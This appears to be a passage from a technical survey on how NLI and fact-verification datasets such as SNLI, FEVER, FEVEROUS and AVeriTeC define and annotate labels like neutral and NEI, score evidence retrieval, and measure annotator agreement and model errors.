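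Some inconsistency remains even in mathematics, where reference should matter less. Many mathematical sentences are general, like "Right adjoints preserve limits", so it seldom matters which particular object or person they are about. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models judged 49 of 495 contradictions between mathematical sentences differently when the two sentences were swapped.

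In *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), Srikanth and Rudinger split each hypothesis into small statements, called atoms, and tested whether a model's verdict on the whole hypothesis was consistent with its verdicts on the atoms. A premise that entails a hypothesis must also entail each of its atoms. According to Blanck and colleagues' summary, models with high accuracy on whole premise-hypothesis pairs were often inconsistent about the atoms.

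### What "neutral" contains

Splitting a hypothesis into separate claims also shows that a single neutral label can cover claims with different levels of support. In SNLI's neutral pair about the smiling woman with the umbrella, the premise establishes the umbrella and makes it likely that she is happy. Only the fairy costume has little support in the premise.

Neutral is a residual class. In MultiNLI's instructions, it applies when the hypothesis is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false given the premise. It therefore includes at least these kinds of pair:

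- **Unrelated text.** A contract clause about disclosure to third parties has no bearing on whether the recipient may keep the information.
- **A more specific hypothesis.** "A person is outdoors" is compatible with "A person is at a park", but the person could be anywhere else outside.
- **A likely but unproved hypothesis.** If a tornado kills four people at a camp full of boy scouts, the victims were probably scouts, but they could have been staff.

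The last two kinds overlap, since "boy scouts" is also more specific than "people". They differ in how probable the text makes the added detail, and annotators have to decide how probable is enough for entailment. The guidelines for the Hebrew dataset in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) state that "sounds likely" is not entailment. They also add a fourth label, "incoherent", for hypotheses too garbled to judge, so that these aren't labeled neutral.

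*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) makes a similar division at the level of words. It sorts the things a hypothesis mentions into four groups by their relation to the premise: equivalent or more general, opposed, more specific, and unrelated. The first group points to entailment, the second to contradiction, and the other two to neutral. The paper's classifier reached 96% accuracy on SICK's entailments and contradictions alone, but 83% when neutral pairs were included. Adding any third label would cause some of this drop.

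People find neutral harder too. SNLI's overall kappa of 0.70 combines 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Each label's kappa is calculated as if annotators had answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pair is neutral. If the three labels are equally common, when one annotator chooses contradiction, a second will do the same about 85% of the time, compared with 81% for entailment and 73% for neutral.

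Neutral probably does worst because people confuse it with both entailment and contradiction, but rarely confuse those two with each other. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, saw this pattern when they relabelled pairs from ContractNLI, a dataset of confidentiality agreements, by strict logic. They changed 109 labels, 107 of them to or from neutral. Most of these changes were to neutral, from entailment in 71 cases and from contradiction in 18.

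One example is a contract clause that lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might well accept this, but it doesn't strictly follow, because the agreement might not state why the party disclosed the information. The clause can therefore count as support under a looser standard and as neutral under a stricter one, so the contents of the neutral class depend on how strictly a dataset defines entailment and contradiction.

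A sentence labelled "neutral" can still be relevant evidence, and so can one labelled "not enough information" in fact verification. Two Wikipedia sentences together support the claim about Claire Danes and her English husband, but each is neutral towards it when read alone. A system that checked each sentence separately and discarded the neutral ones would lose all its evidence for this true claim.

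## FEVER: evidence as part of the verdict

In FEVER, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" consists of a label and the sentences that justify it. Annotators recorded both, and systems have to return both, so a correct label with the wrong sentences receives no credit. Because annotators had to find the evidence as well as judge it, an error in either step can make a gold label wrong.

### Writing the claims

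Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductory sections of about 50,000 pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. These pages were 5,000 of the most visited and the pages they linked to. An annotator saw one sentence and wrote claims based on it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject.

Thorne and colleagues showed annotators a source sentence along with the opening sentence of every Wikipedia page it linked to. This was a compromise, because most claims based on the source sentence alone would have been paraphrases that were trivial to check, and many claims drawn freely from annotators' own knowledge would have been hard to check against Wikipedia. For example, one source sentence lists the countries that border India, and the page on China opened by calling it the world's most populous country. An annotator combined the two into the claim that India shares a land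 border with the world's most populous country.

The annotators then altered each claim in up to six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call mutations. The examples in their instructions all start from the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK:

| Mutation | Altered claim | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Same meaning |
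| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK | The two can't both be true |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France | Neither settles the other |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Neither settles the other |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London | Implies the original |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU | Follows from the original, since the UK was then a member |

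These mutations cover entailment, contradiction and neutral relative to the original claim, but the type of mutation doesn't determine the new claim's label. FEVER's writers started with a type of change rather than a label, as SNLI's workers had, and someone else then labeled the new claim by checking it against Wikipedia. The claim about Obama could well turn out to be supported, since he did visit France as president.

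Negation caused the most trouble because, in trials, most annotators just added "not" to the original claim. Thorne and colleagues therefore changed the interface to highlight any mutation containing "not". They also banned hedged wording such as "might be". The finished claims average 9.4 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word.

### Labelling the claims

Half of the 50 annotators only wrote claims, so at most 25 labelled them. The labellers knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They saw the introduction to that page and to every page it linked to, and they could add the introduction to any other Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

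The central guideline was for annotators to ask themselves whether, given only the sentences they had selected, they had "strong reason to believe the claim is true" or "stronger reason to believe the claim is false". If they weren't certain, they had to ask what further sentences they would need. The full instructions in the paper's appendix use "stronger" in both places. This may be a slip, but the two versions imply different standards. If "stronger" means stronger than the reasons on the other side, evidence that only slightly favours a claim would count as support.

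In practice the standard was probably closer to "strong". Annotators could accept a single sentence if it definitively settled the claim, and Thorne and colleagues asked them to err on the side of caution, which is why the claim that Shakira is Canadian counts as NEI. The question resembles Korman and colleagues' definition of entailment, since both depend on what a reader has good reason to believe. In FEVER, the reasons must also come from the selected sentences. Annotators could use common sense, but not their own knowledge of the facts.

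The annotators and organisers settled some recurring cases with extra rules. Someone who won five Academy Awards also counts as having won three, which is the opposite of the fifth RTE challenge's ruling on the train accident. A claim without a date is treated as timeless, so Wikipedia can support "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" although he died in 2012, but it refutes the claim that he was an astronaut in 2013. Actors are not treated as having done what their characters do, so annotators could not confirm that Tom Cruise took part in a heist in a *Mission: Impossible* film.

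Annotators who found no evidence labeled a claim NEI if some other public source might settle it. They flagged claims that were too vague or too personal for any public source to settle, and Thorne and colleagues left these out. They excluded 6.63% of the claims as vague or ambiguous, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered." FEVER's NEI class is therefore narrower than "neutral" in SNLI and consists mostly of claims that someone could check elsewhere.

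Thorne and colleagues divided the labelled claims into four parts:

| Part of the dataset | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |
| Total | 93,367 | 43,107 | 48,971 | 185,445 |

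The smaller parts of FEVER were balanced by randomly discarding claims with the more common labels. In the training data, by contrast, 55% of the claims are labeled as supported.

### Evidence sets and the scoring rule

One FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots "took place in the most populous county in the USA". Wikipedia's article on the riots places them in Los Angeles County but doesn't give the county's population rank. The sentence that annotators selected from the county's article calls it the most populous in the country but doesn't mention the riots. FEVER groups this sentence with one from the riots article as a single evidence set. About 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence, and about 12% need sentences from more than one page.

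A claim can also have several evidence sets, each of which is enough for the verdict when its sentences are taken together. If a sentence on another page stated that the riots happened in the country's most populous county, it would form a second set by itself.

To score a system's answer to a claim, let *y* be the gold label and *ŷ* the system's label. Let 𝓔 be the collection of evidence sets that annotators recorded, and *P* the set of sentences that the system returned. The answer earns one point or none:

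points = 1 if *ŷ* = *y* and (*y* = NEI, or *E* ⊆ *P* for some *E* in 𝓔)

points = 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊆ means that every sentence in *E* is also in *P*. The FEVER score is the average number of points per claim, and label accuracy is the same average without the condition on evidence. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) adds that *P* can contain at most five sentences. For the claim about the riots, a system that answers "supported" gets no point if it returns only the sentence about Los Angeles County's population, but gets the point if it returns both sentences and three irrelevant ones.

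The scoring rule does not penalise irrelevant sentences within the limit of five, so it favours systems that return more. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a competition that 23 teams entered in July 2018. A team called Papelo found a complete evidence set for only half of the claims that needed one, although 92% of the sentences it returned were correct. Only 22% of the sentences from University College London's team were correct, but the team found complete sets for 83% of those claims and scored 62.5%, against Papelo's 57.4%.

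NEI answers need no evidence, so a program that labels every claim NEI scores 33.3%. Eight of the 23 teams scored lower. If a system finds only the sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County, the right verdict on that evidence is NEI, but the gold label is "supported". Answering NEI scores zero because the label is wrong, and answering "supported" scores zero because the evidence is incomplete. If only the label counted, "supported" would be marked correct.

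In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) criticise joint scores of this kind for ignoring what a model predicts when its evidence is insufficient. They deleted parts of the evidence from FEVER and two similar datasets to test whether models recognise when evidence is insufficient. The models recognised only 21% of the cases where a missing adverb or similar modifier had left the evidence insufficient, and 63% of those where a missing date had.

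A correct label also doesn't show that a system found the annotated evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured label accuracy and evidence retrieval separately on 100 FEVER claims, 66 of which were supported or refuted. They searched all of Wikipedia and gave the results to a small language model for a verdict. A keyword search found a complete evidence set for 43 of the 66 claims, and a search that also compared meanings did so for 54. Yet 66% of the verdicts were correct with the keyword search and 62% with the other, a difference no larger than that between two runs of the same system. The model may have relied on other sentences that also settled the claims, or on what it remembered from training.

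### Why the labels aren't "true" and "false"

Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they didn't consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. "Supported" means that Wikipedia contains sentences that give a reader strong reason to believe the claim. If those sentences are wrong, the claim can be false but still supported. The researchers told claim writers not to check whether their source sentence was accurate.

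Wikipedia pages can also contradict each other. In 2017 one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd, so a claim giving either rank had evidence both for and against it. Other labels have gone out of date. India has since overtaken China in population, so the claim that India borders the world's most populous country is now false, but the 2017 copy of Wikipedia still supports it.

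The NEI label also depends on the source, and on only part of it. Annotators searched only the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, so they could label a claim NEI even if text further down a page supported or refuted it.

### What the annotators missed

Thorne and colleagues calculated the kappa of 0.68 from 7,506 claims, 4% of the data, that five people each labelled. It measures agreement only on the labels, not on the evidence sentences. To check the evidence, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched Wikipedia for every sentence that could count as evidence for 1% of the data. The experts agreed with 95.42% of the sentences that regular annotators had selected (precision), but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences (recall).

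Annotators missed more than a quarter of the evidence, but much of what they missed was redundant. Many of the gaps came from claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly about individual films, when any one of them would do. Some of the gaps were also deliberate, because the instructions told annotators to select only the first of several equally relevant entries, such as films in a list.

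For the third check, Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% fully correct. Only four had the wrong label. In most of the other faulty examples, the label was right but the selected sentences weren't enough to justify it. Accepting evidence often means filling in something the sentence leaves out. A sentence about David Beckham's debut for Manchester United seems to support "David Beckham was with United", but only if the reader takes "United" to mean the football club.

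*CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese dataset built in the same way, suggests that good agreement on labels doesn't guarantee good evidence. Nine university workers wrote and labelled its 30,012 claims from Chinese Wikipedia. Their kappa was 0.79, well above FEVER's. However, when Lin and colleagues reviewed 700 claims, only 84.4% had both the right label and the right evidence. The two teams of reviewers may not have been equally strict.

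Missing evidence has little effect on the labels of supported and refuted claims, but it does affect scoring. If a system supports the claim about Akshay Kumar with a film that the annotators didn't select, it earns no point, even though its answer is correct and justified. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their system's answers that counted as wrong under the scoring rule. In 210 of them (22%), the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed. They argued that the annotations were still good enough for automatic scoring during development and recommended that people judge the unlisted sentences later.

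After the 2018 competition, volunteers began reviewing claims together with sentences that the competing systems had returned. By the time of the competition report, they had reviewed 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled supported or refuted. They also found 87 claims that had been wrongly labelled NotEnoughInfo (NEI) because evidence was missing. Of these, 44 should have been labelled supported and 43 refuted.

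These numbers can't be projected onto the whole dataset, because the organisers chose claims that many systems got wrong. They also favoured sentences from the higher-scoring systems. Evidence that no competing system had found would therefore still be missing, so a later system that searched in a new way could lose points for finding it.

### Evidence for claims that have none

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that the page and sentence number fields in the data files are empty for NEI claims. This is a problem for training, because a model that classifies claims against evidence needs text as input, and it has to learn to output NEI when the retrieved text doesn't settle the claim.

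*KILT* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes FEVER, avoids the problem by leaving out all NEI claims, so its FEVER scores are hard to compare with others. Bekoulis and colleagues mention FEVER scores as high as 86.74 in their review, but that figure comes from KILT's two-label version.

Thorne and colleagues kept the NEI claims and paired them with simulated evidence. One version of the data used a random sentence from all of Wikipedia, and the other used a sentence from the page that their search component ranked nearest to the claim. They trained the same models on each version and tested them twice. In the first test, the models judged supported and refuted claims against the sentences that annotators had selected. In the second, they judged claims against whatever evidence the full system had retrieved.

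| Model and source of simulated NEI evidence | Annotators' sentences | Full system, label only | Full system, label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Stronger model, nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |
| Simpler model, random sentence | 73.81% | 40.63% | 19.42% |
| Simpler model, nearest page | 65.13% | 41.86% | 19.04% |

For the stronger model, random sentences gave the better result in the first test but the worse result in the full system. A random sentence is almost never related to the claim. For example, a claim about Harold Ramis might be paired with a sentence about a village in Poland. A model trained on such pairs can therefore reach high accuracy by answering NEI whenever the sentence is unrelated to the claim, and otherwise choosing between "supported" and "refuted".

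The rule that related sentences always settle a claim fails in the full system, because a search engine returns sentences that resemble the claim whether or not they settle it. For the claim that Ramis was a veteran, it will find sentences about Ramis, and a model that has learned the rule will answer "supported" or "refuted" even if those sentences don't settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues found this pattern in the errors. Training with sentences from the nearest page made the first test harder, but those sentences resembled what the model would later receive.

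The scoring rule enlarges the difference. On labels alone, the model trained on random sentences was less than two points behind. But it was right less often on NEI claims, which need no evidence to count as correct, so more of its correct labels were on claims that also required a complete evidence set, which it often lacked. When evidence counted, the simpler model, which mainly compared word frequencies, scored about the same with both kinds of simulated evidence.

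Newer models have the same weakness. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained verifiers on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, varying only the text paired with NEI claims. They then tested the verifiers on 54 claims paired with related evidence that human reviewers had judged insufficient. A model trained with unrelated passages labelled 22% of these claims NEI and 57% supported. A model trained with related but insufficient passages labelled 69% NEI, and one trained with a fixed placeholder instead of evidence labelled none NEI.

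Qiu and colleagues also ran a smaller check on FEVER, with simple classifiers based on word frequencies. The placeholder failed again, but random sentences did no worse than related ones. This fits the result for Thorne and colleagues' simpler model, and suggests that the choice between random and related sentences matters mainly for models that can judge whether evidence is sufficient.

Pavlíček and colleagues used a general language model that they had not themselves trained on FEVER's labels, but its NEI verdicts also depended on what the search returned. When it could search only 46 annotated passages, which had nothing on the subject of many of the NEI claims, it labelled 24 of 34 correctly. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found related pages and labelled only 6 correctly. Its accuracy on supported and refuted claims barely changed.

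Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether good evidence supported the extra verdicts. Some may have been correct, since the volunteers in 2018 also found evidence for claims labelled NEI. But only four of the 227 examples that Thorne and colleagues reviewed had a wrong label of any kind, so it is more likely that the model usually mistook related sentences for decisive ones. For FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues required annotators to record evidence for NEI claims too, so researchers don't have to simulate it.

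### A model trained on SNLI, and the 2018 baseline

A model trained only on SNLI did poorly at the inference step that ends a FEVER system. Thorne and colleagues tested a version of their stronger model trained this way, and gave it the annotators' evidence sentences so it didn't have to search. It labelled 38.54% of the development claims correctly, when guessing would give 33%. The same type of model reached more than 80% after training on FEVER.

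They didn't analyse its errors, but several differences between the datasets probably contributed. Unlike SNLI's captions, FEVER's evidence contains many names and dates and sometimes runs to several sentences. Many Wikipedia sentences begin with "he" or "she", and the reader can identify the person only from the page title. The model may also have labelled NEI claims as refuted, since Chen and colleagues later found that a model trained on SNLI tended to treat unrelated sentences as contradictory.

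For their full baseline system, Thorne and colleagues used the stronger model trained with sentences from the nearest page. The system first retrieved the five pages that shared the most distinctive words with the claim, then the five sentences from those pages that were most similar to the claim. On the development set, the five pages contained a complete evidence set for 55% of the supported and refuted claims, but the five sentences contained one for only 44%. Even a model that judged every claim perfectly from those sentences would have scored at most 63%.

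On the test set, the baseline chose the correct label for 50.91% of the claims, but its FEVER score was only 31.87%, slightly below the score from always answering NEI. In 58% of the 961 errors that Thorne and colleagues examined, the search found no correct evidence. In 14%, the system found suitable evidence but chose the wrong label.

These results are now outdated. In the competition a few months later, on a different set of test claims, the baseline scored 27.45% and the winning system 64.21%. The winner's label accuracy was four points higher than its score, while the baseline's was 21 points higher, so the winner rarely chose the right label without also finding the evidence.

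## When evidence refutes, says nothing or conflicts

Wikipedia describes Shakira as "a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" and mentions no link to Canada. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" is NEI (not enough info) under FEVER's guidelines but refuted under FEVEROUS's. Both research teams discussed this claim with the same sentence as evidence, but they disagreed about what a reader may conclude when an article doesn't mention something.

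For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to have explicit evidence before refuting a claim that someone is Canadian, such as a sentence reporting that Canada had denied the person citizenship. Their rule assumes that an article can leave out true facts. This caution makes it very hard to refute claims about nationality, occupation or anything else where a person can have more than one. A claim that hardly anyone would believe then gets the same label as one that is really unresolved. FEVER's annotators didn't always follow the rule, and refuted the claim that Adrienne Bailon is an accountant because of a list of her other occupations.

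Aly and colleagues thought a verdict of not enough information (NEI) was "forced and unnatural" for the claim that Shakira is Canadian. They had FEVEROUS's annotators ask themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" and label the claim refuted if the answer was yes. This rule draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which people give as much information as the situation requires. It relies on the assumption that an editor who knew Shakira was also Canadian would have said so, which lets readers infer from the omission that she isn't. Readers similarly infer from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died.

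The FEVEROUS rule can label a true claim as refuted when a Wikipedia article is incomplete. For example, if a singer has a second nationality that the article omits, annotators would label a claim stating that nationality as refuted. Aly and colleagues concede that their rule leaves more room for ambiguity, because the verdict depends partly on what an annotator expects to find on a Wikipedia page.

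An omission is stronger evidence in some articles than in others. Suppose that nine in ten articles about Canadian singers mention Canada, and that articles about other singers never do. If an article doesn't mention Canada, the odds that its subject is Canadian fall to a tenth of what they were. If only half of the articles about Canadian singers mention it, perhaps because many are very short, the odds halve. Annotators following FEVER's rule ignore such evidence, while those following FEVEROUS's rule have to estimate its strength themselves.

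Aly and colleagues told annotators to choose NEI when in doubt and to rely only on what people commonly know. In their example, the claim is that Shakira has type 2 diabetes, and the evidence is that doctors diagnosed her with diabetes when she was ten. A specialist might reject the claim because of her age at diagnosis, but the correct label under the guidelines is NEI because most readers wouldn't know that her age matters.

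### How FEVEROUS was built

Aly and colleagues hired 57 people to write claims and 54 to check them, and nobody checked a claim they had written. Each writer saw either four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia article, with tables twice as common, and wrote three claims:

1. The first claim used only the highlighted sentences or table. The interface told the writer whether to make it true or false, because writers tended to produce true claims when left to choose.
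2. The second claim added information from elsewhere in the article or from other articles.
3. The third claim altered one of the other two, much as FEVER's writers had done. Writers negated the claim 30% of the time and replaced a person, place or other entity another 30%. Otherwise they made it more specific, more general or simply reworded it.

In one example from the guidelines, the first claim is that Luke Summerfield had the most assists at the football club Shrewsbury Town in 2013. The second is that the player with the most assists there in 2013 also played for Liverpool. To check the second claim, an annotator must identify Summerfield from the table and then look up his career. The finished claims average 25 words, counting punctuation marks, compared with 9 in FEVER.

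The checkers could search whole articles from a December 2020 copy of Wikipedia, apart from reference lists and sections flagged as poorly sourced. They could use sentences, table cells, captions and list items as evidence. About two fifths of the evidence sets contain only text, a third contain only table cells, and the rest combine the two. Some sets are large. For example, a claim that a country won the most gold medals requires every cell in the medals column.

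The guidelines told checkers not to use sentences with words such as "probably" or "might" as evidence. Annotators for the first RTE challenge were more lenient and inferred from "perhaps as early as the 5th century" that people had settled Jakarta that early.

For NEI claims, checkers had to record the most relevant information they had found, even though it didn't settle the claim. They also had to choose NEI if a claim took more than ten minutes. An NEI label can therefore mean a checker ran out of time. This was probably uncommon, since the average check took less than three minutes.

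The scoring rule is FEVER's without the exception for NEI claims. With *y* and *ŷ* again as the gold and predicted labels, 𝓔 as the annotated evidence sets and *P* as the returned evidence, it is:

points = 1 if *ŷ* = *y* and *E* ⊆ *P* for some *E* in 𝓔

points = 0 otherwise

*P* can contain up to five sentences and 25 table cells. A system that always answers NEI and returns no evidence now scores zero instead of 33%. But several sentences may be equally relevant to a claim without settling it, and a system that returns a different one from the annotator gets no point, even if its label is correct.

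In 2021, Aly and colleagues' baseline system scored 18% on the test set. It found a complete evidence set for only 29% of the claims, so most of its failures came from the search for evidence.

### Claims with several parts

FEVEROUS's long claims often combine several statements. The guidelines split one example into five parts: that Mary Lamb existed, that she was a scientist, that she owned five sheep, that they had black fleece, and that she didn't use them in her experiments. An annotator needs evidence for every part to support the claim, but evidence against one part is enough to refute it.

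With two parts, the rule gives these verdicts for the whole claim:

| | Second part supported | Second part NEI | Second part refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First part supported** | Supported | NEI | Refuted |
| **First part NEI** | NEI | NEI | Refuted |
| **First part refuted** | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

Logicians know this table as the strong three-valued conjunction of Stephen Kleene. If the labels are ranked with refuted lowest, NEI in the middle and supported highest, the whole claim gets the lowest label of any of its parts:

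*v*(*A* and *B*) = min(*v*(*A*), *v*(*B*))

The rule applies to claims with any number of parts. If Wikipedia confirmed every part of a claim about Mary Lamb except what she did with her sheep, the claim would be labeled NEI, as would a claim with no support.

The table is reliable only if the labels of the parts determine the label of the whole, which isn't always true. If an article doesn't give a footballer's birthplace, "She was born in Leeds" and "She was born in York" are both NEI, and the table gives NEI for the claim that she was born in both cities. But nobody can be born in two cities, so an annotator should label that claim refuted, even without any evidence about her.

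Claims with "because" don't fit the table either. The guidelines for the *AVeriTeC* dataset (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) agree with the table on ordinary compound claims but make an exception for claims such as "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies". Annotators have to judge whether her support for the subsidies caused her victories, not whether she won or supported them, so the claim could be false even if both parts were true.

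### Where annotators disagreed

Aly and colleagues had two or three people independently check a sample of claims, and these checks made up about a tenth of all the annotations. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 overall. Pairs of annotators chose identical evidence for 42% of the claims, and kappa was 0.92 in those cases, compared with 0.11 when their evidence had nothing in common. Aly and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from choosing different evidence, not from reading the same evidence differently.

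This is probably right, but 0.92 is too high an estimate of how well people agree once they have the same text. Annotators choose evidence to justify a verdict, so two people who reach the same verdict are more likely to select the same cells. When a claim is easy, with one obvious cell to find, annotators also choose the same evidence and the same label. Agreement is lower when researchers fix the evidence in advance, with a kappa of 0.75 for TabFact, whose annotators judge claims against a given table, and 0.70 for SNLI.

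In a third of the cases where two FEVEROUS annotators disagreed, one of them had chosen NEI, although only 5% of the dataset's claims have that label. Presumably that annotator's search had often missed evidence that the other found. In the remaining cases, one annotator labeled the claim as supported and the other as refuted. Aly and colleagues attribute these cases to miscounted table cells, overlooked details in long claims, pages that were hard to find, and slips, none of which is a disagreement about how strong evidence must be.

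Models had difficulty with NEI even when they didn't have to search for evidence. Aly and colleagues gave a language model the annotators' evidence and measured its F1 for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is correct when it uses a label) and recall (the share of claims with that label that it finds). The model scored 0.89 for supported claims and 0.87 for refuted claims, but 0.05 for NEI. Training it first on inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, raised the NEI score only to 0.09.

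The larger improvement came from more NEI examples, of which the training data contained only 2,241. Aly and colleagues made more by taking claims whose evidence combined sentences and tables, then deleting a sentence or a whole table. Adding these examples raised the model's F1 for NEI to 0.34. Some of them were probably mislabelled, because the deleted evidence may not have been needed. For 27% of the claims that two people checked, one annotator selected all the evidence the other did and more.

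The model's low scores for NEI therefore have a different cause from the annotators' disagreements. The annotators often saw different evidence, whereas the model was given the right evidence but failed to detect that information was missing.

### When sources disagree

FEVER and FEVEROUS have no label for conflicting evidence. Their claims are based on Wikipedia, where an annotator could usually find one answer, although it gave two different ranks for Pakistan's economy in 2017. Claims that circulate in public more often have credible evidence both for and against them.

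Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian (2020), in *CLIMATE-FEVER*, adapted FEVER's method to claims about climate change from the internet. They had help from climate scientists but found that it was "no easy task". The dataset pairs each of its 1,535 claims with five statements from Wikipedia, and up to five annotators labelled each statement as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes how these judgments become a label for the claim. The majority decides the label of each statement, and ties count as NEI. If *s* statements support the claim and *r* refute it, then the claim is:

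- supported if *s* > 0 and *r* = 0;
- refuted if *s* = 0 and *r* > 0;
- disputed if *s* > 0 and *r* > 0;
- NEI if *s* = *r* = 0.

Under this rule, the label depends only on whether there is any evidence on each side. Four supporting statements and one refuting statement make a claim disputed, while one supporting statement and four irrelevant ones make it supported. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fact-checking system, reports 655 supported claims, 253 refuted, 153 disputed and 474 NEI. About a tenth of the claims had evidence on both sides among only five statements.

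*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a disputed label can arise. Sources can disagree about a single fact, or they can agree on the facts while one part of the claim is right and another wrong. Its example of the second is a post asserting that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. One source may confirm that deaths rose and another may deny that the study blames vaccines, without the two contradicting each other. FEVEROUS's rule for compound claims would make the post refuted, but counting one source as support and the other as refutation makes it disputed.

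Two sources can appear to conflict when they describe different years. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that "52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas". HerO, an existing system, found a recent source with that figure and another giving 36% for 2008. It judged the claim refuted, although the older figure doesn't describe the current population. The paper's method instead has one language model argue for each claim, a second argue against it, and a third decide. This improved accuracy by 3.0% with the annotators' evidence and 1.8% with retrieved evidence.

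### AVeriTeC's fourth label

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. An annotator read each organisation's article and reconstructed its reasoning as questions, 2.6 per claim on average, with answers from the web. The annotator couldn't cite the article, and the search tool returned only pages published before the claim. A second annotator then saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a verdict. If it differed from the first annotator's verdict, new annotators repeated both steps, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the new verdicts also differed. About a quarter of the claims went through this second round.

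The dataset has the usual three labels and a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers several kinds of claim:

- The sources disagree.
- The claim is true but leaves out something important, such as that Alice has never lost an election when she has only ever run unopposed.
- The situation has recently changed, such as when Alice supports industrial subsidies now but used to oppose them.

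In the example about elections, the evidence consistently supports the claim, but the claim is misleading. FEVEROUS's annotators would have had only the three usual labels, and the question about feeling misled might well have led them to label the claim refuted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also treat claims about whole periods differently. They label "Poland has had no terror attacks" as refuted rather than conflicting, because a single attack disproves it.

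The AVeriTeC guidelines return to Shakira and refute the claim for a clearer reason than FEVEROUS's. So much information about her is available that a connection to Canada would have shown up, which makes it "extremely unlikely" that she is Canadian. An annotator therefore has to ask whether evidence would exist if the claim were true. The guidelines apply this test to other cases:

| Claim | What the annotator found | Label |
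|---|---|---|
| Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence | No record of an earlier one, but a record might not be online | Not enough evidence |
| India's government has announced that it will shut down the internet | No announcement in English, but the government doesn't normally make them in English | Not enough evidence |
| India's central bank has banned 2,000-rupee notes | The bank posts all its announcements on its website, and this one isn't there | Refuted |

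In the last case, the annotator first asked where the bank publishes its announcements and then searched there. This avoids FEVEROUS's reliance on the annotator's expectations, because the evidence includes a reason to think the search would have found something.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators repeat the questions and verdicts for 100 AVeriTeC claims. The resulting kappa of 0.619 isn't directly comparable with FEVER's 0.68, because its formula sets chance agreement at 25%, as if annotators who guess would choose each of the four labels equally often. A kappa of 0.619 therefore means that the annotators gave the same verdict on about 71% of the claims. Fleiss's kappa, which was used for FEVER, accounts for how common each label is and gives 0.503 for AVeriTeC. Some of the gap between the datasets is to be expected, since AVeriTeC has an extra label and its annotators searched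 the whole web.

### Results on AVeriTeC

A scoring rule for evidence is harder to write when the evidence can come from anywhere on the web. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used METEOR, a measure of word overlap, to compare a system's questions and answers with the annotators', and gave no credit for a verdict when the score was below 0.25. But when two groups of people investigated the same 100 claims, their questions and answers averaged only 0.22 when compared with each other, so many pieces of good evidence would fail this test. For example, to compare how much people drink in South Africa and in other countries, one annotator might look up South Africa's rank in alcohol consumption and another the litres per person.

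The organisers of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition replaced word overlap with a measure that uses a language model to judge how much of the annotators' evidence a system has found. Scores from before and after this change aren't comparable. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) reports that systems could use only openly available language models and had to check each claim in under a minute. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) extends the competition format to claims that combine pictures and words, which AVeriTeC leaves out.

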